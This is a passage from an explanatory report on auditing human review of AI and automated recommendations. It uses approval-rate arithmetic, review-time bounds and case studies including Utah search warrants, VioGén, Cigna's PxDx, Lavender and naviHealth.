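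### Defensive agreement and defensive rejection

A reviewer who must explain a decision also has a reason to choose the one that is easiest to explain. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting. Accountability could push them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

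*Defensive agreement* means following the AI because it is safer for the reviewer, even when the AI is wrong. Suppose a clerk thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommended refusal is mistaken. If the clerk follows the AI and the refusal is wrong, part of the blame falls on the software and the clerk loses the equivalent of $500. If the clerk wrongly overrides the AI, the clerk takes all the blame and loses $1,000. The expected loss is 0.6 × $500 = $300 for following the AI and 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 for overriding it, so the clerk signs a refusal that is probably wrong. Doubling both penalties makes this worse, because the advantage of following grows from $100 to $200. Even if the clerk has read the whole file, the penalties keep what they found from changing the decision.

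In a study led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed if an AI had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists being sued over a missed abnormality, and that different groups were told different things about an AI's findings. The radiologist missed the brain bleed in every version of that case. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

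Jurors were more lenient when they knew about the AI's mistakes. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. A hospital that measures its AI's error rate may therefore make it safer for its radiologists to use their own judgment.

The same research group then varied how the radiologist had read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about an AI that had correctly flagged a scan and a radiologist who wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The extra reading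 made jurors less likely to find fault even though it had caught nothing, so a hospital could adopt double reading purely for legal protection. Double reading might also catch more bleeds, since the radiologist forms a view before seeing the AI's, but the jurors' answers can't show whether it does.

None of this measures how radiologists behave, and reading a short case is not the same as sitting through a trial. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, thinks radiologists do avoid disagreeing with the AI because being wrong would be used against them, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. Following an AI may also carry less legal risk than doctors fear. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment with 2,000 American adults that suggested this, even for nonstandard treatment.

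AI advice may not protect reviewers from blame any better than a human colleague's advice would. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI when someone had followed selfish advice, but they punished the person no less for following a human than for following an AI. Selfish behavior is very different from an honest misdiagnosis, so this is only weak evidence of how juries or employers would react.

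In *defensive rejection*, the reverse, a reviewer overrides an AI that is probably right because approval would be harder to defend. If newspapers have just attacked the benefits agency for letting a computer cut off families, the clerk may start reversing sound refusals. Even a few such reversals in every hundred could outweigh the errors the clerk catches. Fear of the same lawsuit can produce both reactions in one person. A radiologist who dreads missing a bleed may accept a doubtful alarm from the AI but order another scan when the AI reports nothing wrong.

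### When responsibility helps

Penalties can't supply most of what a reviewer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account by Sterz and colleagues in which a reviewer needs power, knowledge, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. Blame mainly affects intention. If a clerk has no file and only a few seconds per claim, the agency should fix both problems before holding the clerk responsible.

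Once a reviewer can check properly, the kind of accountability matters. In their 1999 review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people think most self-critically when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. They should also not know the audience's views, and the audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. A complaint that reaches the clerk six months after a refusal meets almost none of these conditions.

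Lerner and Tetlock also favour asking how someone reached a decision over judging only how it turned out. This avoids punishing a reviewer for bad luck, but a clerk can satisfy it by filling in the right boxes. A forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, suggests judging both the method and the result. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their methods, and they shared knowledge better than those who answered only for results. But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, while a clerk may never find out about wrong refusals that nobody appeals.

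The benefits agency could follow this advice by telling the clerk in advance that an experienced caseworker will review a random sample of decisions each month. The caseworker would ask for the clerk's reasons, work out the correct answer, and treat a wrong approval of the AI's recommendation as seriously as an equally harmful wrong override. In the earlier example, a $1,000 penalty for either error would make following the AI cost the clerk $600 on average and overriding it $400, so the clerk would reject the AI's refusal, which was probably wrong.

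An agency can find out whether making its clerks answerable improves their checking by introducing the new rule in half of its offices first. If the catch rate rises there and the false rejection rate doesn't, the rule is improving the checking. If both rise, the clerks may only have become more nervous.

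## What does an approval rate reveal?

An approval rate is often the only number an auditor gets. It doesn't distinguish rejections that stop an error from rejections that throw out a correct recommendation:

*rejection rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false rejection rate*

At the benefits agency, 3% of the 10,000 monthly recommendations are wrong. Suppose a careful clerk catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the correct recommendations. The clerk rejects 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.005, or about 2.9%, of all recommendations and approves 97.1%. A careless colleague who never opens a file and rejects 3% of the recommendations at random approves 97%, nearly the same share.

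| | Careful clerk | Random clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Errors stopped, out of 300 | 240 | 9 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 9,700 | about 49 | 291 |
| Wrong decisions that remain, if each rejection reverses the recommendation | about 109 | 582 |

With no clerk, the agency would make 300 wrong decisions. The random clerk nearly doubles that number, yet a director who ranked the two clerks by how often they challenge the machine would put the random clerk slightly ahead.

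### What the rate can rule out

A clerk can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject, so the catch rate can't exceed the rejection rate divided by the error rate. Suppose 3% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the clerk rejects 1%. Even if every rejection is right, the clerk catches only 100 of the 300 errors, or one third. If those rejections include 0.5% of the correct recommendations, the catch rate drops to about 17%.

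The same arithmetic applies to a clerk who rejects too many claims. If only 300 claims were wrong and the clerk rejected 1,000, at least 700 of the rejections were mistakes.

No approval rate an agency is likely to see can prove that a clerk is good at catching errors. A clerk who rejects 300 claims may have found all 300 errors or none of them. With a 3% error rate, the approval rate would prove that the clerk had caught at least one error only if they had rejected more than 97% of all claims.

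In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) recommends comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides an imperfect machine is not reviewing. This is the limiting case of the bound, since a reviewer who rejects nothing has a catch rate of zero. A zero override rate shows that the reviewer caught no errors, but that person may still have read every file and agreed with the machine each time. The rate also means little in a short queue. Someone who has seen 50 outputs from a machine that errs 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of having seen no errors.

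### Finding the error rate without the clerk

The bound is only as accurate as the error rate used to calculate it, and that rate can't come from the clerk's own decisions. If an agency counts overrides as the AI's mistakes, the software will appear more accurate when clerks check less. The vendor's accuracy figure is a poor substitute if the vendor tested the system on other claimants or under older benefit rules.

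A better method is a *blinded re-review*. An experienced caseworker decides a random sample of all the claims, including those where the clerk rejected the AI's recommendation, without seeing the AI's output or the clerk's decision. If 30 of 1,000 sampled recommendations are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 4%. The auditor should use the lower end. A clerk who rejects 1% of recommendations then has a catch rate of at most half, which is still a bad result. If six of 200 are wrong, the true error rate could be as low as 1.4% and the catch rate as high as about 70%, so the result wouldn't prove much.

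Appeals offer an easier check that doesn't require an error rate. Every successful appeal against a recommendation the clerk approved reveals an error the clerk missed. If the clerk rejected 100 of a month's recommendations and appeals later overturned 150 that the clerk had approved, the clerk caught at most 100 of 250 errors, or 40%. The true figure is probably lower, because people who were wrongly paid don't appeal and many who were wrongly refused give up.

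### Innocent reasons for a high approval rate

The AI may simply be accurate. If only one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, a perfect clerk approves 99.9%.

An approval rate may also be high because someone removed the weak cases before the reviewer saw them. The benefits agency could set its software to send doubtful claims straight to caseworkers, leaving the clerk only the easy ones. The high rate would then reflect good screening, and the clerk might be adding very little.

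Deterrence is harder to detect because the reviewer does deserve credit for it. Suppose police officers would file 100 applications for search warrants if nobody checked them, and 20 would lack proper grounds. Because the officers expect a judge to read the applications, they file the 80 good ones and only two of the bad ones. A judge who catches both approves about 98% and has helped prevent 20 improper searches. A judge who reads nothing approves 100%, but the officers still hold back the other 18 bad applications until they find out that the judge isn't reading them.

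In AI review, deterrence has to work through the people who enter the data, adjust the settings or sell the system, because the prospect of review doesn't affect the software itself. An auditor can look for signs of deterrence in these people's behavior before the review, such as how many drafts they withdraw and whether their submissions get worse when they know a lenient reviewer is on duty.

### Search warrants in Utah

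Utah judges review police applications for search warrants through an electronic system that records when they open each application and when they decide. No AI is involved, but the judge's job resembles the clerk's because each reads a one-sided request and usually approves it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyses 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

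Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. When a judge sends back a weak application and the officer fixes it, the review has worked, but the final approval rate counts the case as just another approval. An auditor should therefore ask for decisions on first submissions. Even those leave out some of the screening, because officers withdrew about 4% of first submissions before any decision, and prosecutors in some districts commonly check drafts.

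Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, and one approval in ten took under a minute. Judges spent a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds on approvals and 6 minutes 54 seconds on denials. The extra time may partly reflect the need to give a reason for a denial, but it still suggests that judges weren't denying applications at random. Electronic filing probably doesn't explain the speed, since a 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

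Some people who saw the results took them as proof that the process was broken. Others thought that officers had learned what the law requires and that judges were experienced enough to find the important paragraph in a few minutes. The authors lean towards the critics, but they reject the idea of pure rubber-stamping. They think judges probably stop the worst applications and miss subtler faults.

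The approval rate for search warrants can't show how often judges approve applications they should reject, because nobody knows how many should have failed. Officers must show "probable cause", roughly a reasonable basis for believing that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. When researchers asked 166 judges in 1982 how much certainty this standard requires, the answers ranged from 10% to 90%. Later challenges in court don't supply the missing number either. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants got physical evidence thrown out in only 0.69% of cases.

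The share of unlawful applications that judges could have caught depends heavily on how many they approved, and that figure is missing. Judges denied about 7% of first submissions. If 1% of the applications they approved were unlawful, they caught at most 88% of all unlawful applications, and if 5% were, they caught at most 60%.

Researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with very weak grounds. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and obtained permission to take DNA from two people, although the application did not clearly connect the gun to any need for DNA. The researchers also read 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a request of nearly 2,700 words for a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. Another spent 39 seconds on a warrant that named no owner and let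 an officer seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". These examples show that errors got through, but not how often.

### The dispute over three minutes

Utah's judiciary disputes the timings, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary says it pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to correct them. The judiciary's own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant.

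The judiciary's average of twelve minutes and the study's median of three conflict less than they seem to. Half the reviews in the study took three minutes or less, but the mean was about 9 minutes without 17 extreme cases and nearly 23 minutes with them. A few very long reviews can raise a mean, and the recorded time includes any break a judge takes with an application open. If the judiciary's average is also a mean, most reviews could still have taken only a few minutes.

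The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess. Some judges reported that the system threw them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock and made their reviews look shorter. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that their version of the data probably wouldn't show it.

When an earlier set of timings came out, court officials gave The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) two other explanations for short review times. A judge who has denied an application needs little time to check the corrected version, and an officer in a large investigation may repeat the same facts in several applications. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations by leaving out resubmissions and near-identical applications, and the review times barely changed.

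### Job seekers in Poland and VioGén in Spain

In 2014, Poland's public employment service began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". The profile determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work offered 22 set answers. The rules made it difficult to change a person's profile.

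If clerks rarely changed a profile under such rules, that would be weak evidence that they agreed with it. A clerk who spots a mistake but doesn't correct it because the rules make that difficult produces the same record as one who never looked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the unemployed had no right to appeal, so an auditor can't use appeals as a check either. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that studied statistics from 100 labour offices, called for such a right. It would have been fairer to the people the computer had misjudged, and would have begun to show how many of them there were.

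Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers answer a set of questions, and the resulting score determines how much protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says that officers could raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* also gives the 95% figure. This was an outside audit that had to reverse-engineer the system, because the interior ministry took no action on an offer of a free internal audit. Both sources may be repeating the same old figure, so an auditor shouldn't count it as two findings or assume that it describes police practice today.

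Even a current approval rate of 95% would be hard to interpret. Suppose the score is too low for 10% of women. Officers who change 5% of the scores then correct at most half of those errors. If the score is too low for only 2%, the same officers might be correcting all of those scores and raising some others unnecessarily. If officers only ever raise scores, they never correct one that is too high, however carefully they read. That error is less serious than leaving a woman in danger, but it uses up protection that someone else may need.

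In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the police accepted the score and that she went home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Any large low-risk group will include some women who are later attacked, so one death can't establish how often the system or the officers get it wrong. But Gemma Galdon, the head of Eticas, argues in The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) that without independent audits, the ministry can't confidently call such a death an isolated case.

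The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. That would suggest the software and the protection that follows from it are working, but it wouldn't show that the officers' review adds anything. That depends on whether the few scores officers change turn out better than the computer's.

### Comparisons that tell reviewers apart

Several approval rates together can distinguish the careful clerk from the random clerk, though a single rate can't, because the careful clerk rejects more often when the AI makes more errors and the random clerk doesn't. Suppose two thirds of the agency's claims are simple renewals, where the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and one third are disability claims, where it is wrong 7% of the time. Suppose also that a faulty software update later doubles the overall error rate from 3% to 6%.

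| | Share of recommendations wrong | Careful clerk rejects | Random clerk rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 1% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Disability claims | 7% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| All claims, before the update | 3% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| All claims, after the update | 6% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

If a clerk's catch rate and false rejection rate stay the same after the update, the auditor can divide the change in the rejection rate by the change in the error rate to get the catch rate minus the false rejection rate. The careful clerk's rejection rate rises by 2.4 percentage points while the error rate rises by 3, which gives a difference of about 80 percentage points, compared with zero for the random clerk.

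This estimate needs a separate error rate for each period. Its main assumption may fail, because clerks may read more closely once they hear that the software has gone wrong, and the new errors may be easier to spot. The comparison between types of claim can also mislead, because a clerk who distrusts disability claims and rejects 6% of them unread would match the careful clerk's figures. A rejection rate that stays the same when errors double is therefore more informative than one that changes, because it is hard to explain if anybody is checking.

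Comparing reviewers can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the error rate. Within the same Utah districts, some judges approved nearly every application while colleagues approved less than 80%. Suppose two such judges receive equally strong sets of applications, and one rejects none while the other rejects 20 in every 100. If no applications deserved rejection, the strict judge made 20 mistakes per 100. If 10 did, each judge made at least 10, and if 20 did, the lenient judge made 20. In every case, the two make at least 20 mistakes between them for every 100 applications each judge sees, although the rates don't show which judge is at fault.

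Applications in Utah were not equally strong, though. Several officers told the researchers that they often held an application back for a more favourable judge. If they did this mainly with weak applications, the strict judges saw stronger ones than their colleagues did, and the judges' standards differed more than their approval rates. Judges may also reasonably disagree about borderline cases, since probable cause leaves so much to their discretion. The benefits agency can avoid the first problem by assigning claims to its clerks at random, and reduce the second by having a caseworker re-decide some of the claims on which two clerks disagree.

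### Why a target for overrides backfires

A director who learns that clerks approve nearly everything may want to set a quota, such as overriding at least 3% of recommendations. Clerks could meet it most easily by overriding recommendations at random. More cautious clerks could pick claimants who seem unlikely to complain, or correct the spelling of a street name and log it as an override. Some people in Holstein and colleagues' experiment gamed their bonus in much the same way.

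The quota leads to bad decisions and also hides which clerks are missing errors. Before the quota, if 3% of recommendations were wrong and a clerk rejected only 0.2%, the clerk must have missed at least 93% of the errors. Under the quota, the same clerk rejects 3% and could be catching anywhere from none to all of the errors, and the log shows little difference between clerks.

A cap on overrides is just as harmful. If 3% of recommendations are wrong and managers allow clerks to override only 1%, the clerks can catch at most a third of the errors, however carefully they review. Managers may still favor a cap because they see overrides as delays, or because a vendor presents a low override rate as proof that its product works.

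de Figueiredo and colleagues raise a similar objection to making judges spend a minimum time on each warrant: officers would wait longer, but the judges might not read any more. They prefer random audits, in which another judge examines some of the decisions. At the benefits agency, the approval rate can help to decide where to send the auditor, for example to the clerk whose rejections didn't move after the faulty update. It is more likely to stay useful for that if it plays no part in the clerk's pay or appraisal.

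## What do review times, workload and authority reveal?

An auditor may be able to tell from the working hours of the benefits agency's clerk whether the clerk read the files, which a 97% approval rate can't show. Reading the evidence in a case takes some minimum time. If the clerk had less than that per case on average, they can't have reviewed every case, however conscientious they were.

To set the minimum time, the auditor could ask several experienced caseworkers to decide 50 old claims without seeing the AI's recommendations, then use the typical time of the fastest one who got nearly all of them right. This deliberately favors the clerk, so that the test identifies only impossible reviews and not hurried ones. Suppose the minimum is four minutes, when an ordinary reading takes ten. For written evidence, reading speed gives a rough cross-check. Most adults read about 240 words a minute,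 so the Utah judge who approved a request of nearly 2,700 words in 46 seconds would have had to read about fifteen times as fast to read it all.

### One clerk's day

The agency's 10,000 monthly recommendations come to about 476 on each of 21 working days.

| One clerk's day | |
|---|---|
| Paid hours | 8 hours |
| Breaks, meetings and telephone calls | 1.5 hours |
| Time left for review | 390 minutes |
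| Recommendations in the queue | 476 |
| Time available for each | 49 seconds |
| Shortest competent reading | 4 minutes |
| Most files the clerk could have read | 97, or 20% |

If the clerk cleared the queue, at least 379 recommendations went through unread. The auditor can calculate this from the staff rota and the queue length alone, so the test works even where the software doesn't log individual reviews.

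The clerk's catch rate could still be higher than 20%. Files picked at random would contain about a fifth of the day's errors, but in the earlier example, disability claims were a third of the total and contained over three quarters of the errors. A clerk who read only those claims all day would see files containing about 47% of all the errors. The auditor should ask how the clerk decides which files to open and compare the answer with the log.

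Reviewers don't always choose well what to check. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for borderline marks, or for answers the AI was likely to over-reward. They also liked to concentrate on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, though this is a poor way to find errors.

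Like the Utah timings, logged review times can include breaks. They can also understate reading time if the clerk reads the file in another program and opens the approval screen only to sign. A useful check is whether longer files take more time. If a two-page renewal and a 40-page disability claim both take 45 seconds, the clerk probably isn't reading the claim.

Enough time doesn't prove that a review was real, since a clerk with ten minutes per claim might spend most of them answering emails.

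### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, screens some claims with a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). The software compares a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that aren't on an approved list. A company doctor then signs the denial. PxDx is much simpler than a modern AI model, and Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to a lawsuit that the process is even an "algorithm", but the doctor's position is still much like the clerk's.

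ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reports that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but an auditor can estimate review time without it by using the number of denials. An internal scorecard listed 121,000 denials by one doctor in the first two months of 2022. If the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 working days, each denial would have received an average of 9.5 seconds. If the doctor had worked twelve hours a day without a day off, the average would have been 21 seconds. Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about these counts.

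Whether 10 or 20 seconds is enough depends on what the doctor has to review. Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides' lawyers, Cigna says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. An experienced doctor might well compare two codes with a familiar policy in 10 seconds, but would mostly be checking a comparison the software had already made. The reason a particular patient needed the test would be in the medical record, which former employees say the doctors didn't see.

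One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, appealed. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case individually and wrongly upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient needs the test to find out about a deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

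Cost probably explains the speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Reviewing those claims in the ordinary way would have cost more than it saved. But many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna still needed a doctor to sign each denial, even though the savings couldn't pay for much of the doctor's time.

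These figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the work on PxDx, says it was meant to stop payment for care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful. Appeals won't show the error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let some claims about the review process, called PxDx, continue. The patients say their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that such a promise can't mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling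 doesn't establish what the doctors did. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had never been used on their cases. An auditor should also confirm which process handled a case before drawing conclusions from its review time.

The case has moved slowly since then. In August 2026, the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed extending the deadlines to 29 October for the patients to apply for class-action status and to 11 January 2027 for Cigna to reply. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027.

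### Twenty seconds per target

In *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Yuval Abraham (2024) described an AI system of the same name that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army began to rely on it after a manual check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, approving dozens a day and having "zero added value as a human" apart from providing a stamp of approval.

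The officers said reviewers spent the 20 seconds confirming that the target was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. That check could catch cases where the system had marked a woman, such as one using a phone it had linked to a militant. It couldn't reveal that a man was a civil defence worker or merely shared a militant's name, and the officers said Lavender made both mistakes. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700.

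Reviewing sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, so a shortage of hours doesn't fully explain why the reviews were so fast. The officers said nobody required them to examine the underlying intelligence, so more time under the same instructions might have changed little.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both this and the officers' accounts could be accurate, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. The approval times and records of which intelligence files each officer opened would resolve much of the dispute, but the army hasn't published them.

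### The naviHealth target

A reviewer may have plenty of time and still be under pressure not to disagree. In 2020 UnitedHealth, another American insurer, bought naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation in a nursing facility. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehab stays within 1% of the program's projections. For a projected stay of 20 days, that goal allows a difference of less than five hours.

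If the goal applied to each patient, a care coordinator who recommended three more days than the program projected would miss it. If it applied to an average, the coordinator could offset those days by shortening other patients' stays. Either way, the goal rewards agreement with the program, so an auditor cannot treat close agreement as evidence that the projections are accurate.

UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict only as "a guide", and it disputes in court that the program makes coverage decisions. The patients' remaining claims, for breach of contract, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make those decisions.

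Auditors can use the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) as a guide to which documents bear on that question. The judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. The order also covers the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board and the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, but not the program's source code.

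The personnel records go back to November 2017, although UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict only in July 2019. The judge reasoned that changes in incentives, discipline and denials when the program arrived were directly relevant. Auditors elsewhere can also compare records from before and after the software was introduced. A length-of-stay goal introduced with the software is stronger evidence of pressure to follow the software than a goal that managers had already used for years.

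The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Pressure on staff could explain the rise, but so could the insurer refusing long stays that patients didn't need.

The court has not yet decided how much influence nH Predict had. In May 2026 it reset the deadlines for evidence and class-action status in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In August, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) objected that UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

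### What a reviewer needs besides time

At the benefits agency, an auditor could look for the other conditions in these places:

| Condition | In the logs | In interviews | In personnel and policy records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence beyond the AI's output | Did the clerk open the payslip before approving? | Ask the clerk to demonstrate how they would discover that a recommendation was wrong. | The clerk's access rights to case files |
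| Competence | How often do two clerks given the same claim disagree? | Ask the clerk to decide an unfamiliar claim and explain the rule. | Qualifications, training dates and past experience of deciding claims by hand |
| Power to reject | How many extra steps does a rejection take, and how often does a supervisor reverse it? | Ask who has to agree before a rejection takes effect. | The job description and the written limits on the clerk's authority |
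| No penalty for disagreeing | Does time spent on a rejection count against the clerk's quota? | Ask former clerks what happened to people who rejected a lot. | Targets, appraisals, bonuses and disciplinary files |

Evidence from the same system as the recommendation may be of little use to a reviewer. Suppose the agency's AI misreads a payslip, recommends a refusal and repeats the wrong income in its summary of the file. A clerk who reads only the summary will see nothing that conflicts with the recommendation. For software security, Ghanem proposes measuring this problem by dividing the share of the system's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of errors from an independent source that the reviewer misses. The same measure would work here. If the clerk misses all of the misread payslips but only half of the independent errors, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the clerk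 misses both kinds of error at the same rate.

Written reasons can help show whether the clerk used the evidence. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that reviewers in high-stakes work justify their decisions in their own words. At the agency, a note that mentions a figure found in the payslip but not in the AI's summary is good evidence that the clerk opened the payslip. Many identical notes suggest copying and pasting, though a clerk could also use a chatbot to write varied ones.

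Reviewers often have less power to reject in practice than their job description gives them. If approving a claim takes one click but rejecting it takes a ten-minute form and a supervisor's consent, a clerk with 49 seconds per claim can't reject many. The auditor should try to reject a test claim and time how long it takes.

Penalties for disagreeing rarely appear in a written policy, so the auditor has to look for them in how managers treat people. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who took the time to open patient files would presumably have looked worse on it, even if nobody had told the doctor not to open them. At the agency, the auditor could compare the appraisals of clerks who were equally accurate but rejected different numbers of recommendations. If the clerks who rejected more recommendations got consistently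 worse appraisals, the other clerks have probably noticed.

### When faster review does no visible harm

He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, but the share that the firm later undid didn't rise. This is evidence against the assumption that a heavier workload must let more bad changes through.

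The AI may have written better code than the developers did, or automated tests may have caught the faults before anyone looked. Reviewers may have known which changes were risky and concentrated on those. Or human review may never have caught much, in which case stretching it further would make little difference. Unlike a benefit claim, code is something a computer can run and test, so a reviewer may be able to approve a change safely without reading every line. An auditor should therefore treat a sudden rise in workload as a reason to investigate, not as proof that errors are getting through. But a reviewer who had ten seconds for 500 lines of code didn't read them, even if the product worked perfectly.

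The revert rate also misses many faults, because developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is easier than repairing it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and other code may soon depend on a bad change, which makes it hard to remove. A busier team may also notice fewer faults. Suppose 4% of changes used to be faulty and developers reverted half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If 8% are now faulty and developers revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2%. Even if code quality and the revert rate both stay the same, twice as many changes means twice as many faults reaching users.

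To find out which of these happened, a firm could give experienced programmers a random sample of approved changes from before and after the increase, without saying which were which. The programmers would look for faults that nobody had reverted, including any that colleagues had quietly fixed in a later change.

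## Why do attentive reviewers miss machine errors?

Even with enough time, evidence and authority, a clerk can approve most of the wrong recommendations. People often trust machines too much, their attention fades, and they stop looking for errors that seldom occur. Their own judgment also shifts towards the first answer they see. A conscientious clerk can therefore have the same catch rate as one who never opens a file, and an auditor who looks only at that rate may accuse the conscientious clerk of not trying.

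### Trusting the machine

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of *commission* and *omission*. A clerk makes an error of commission by approving a wrong refusal even though the payslip contradicts it, and an error of omission by overlooking a second income because the software didn't flag it.

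*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often radiologists follow wrong suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

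| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

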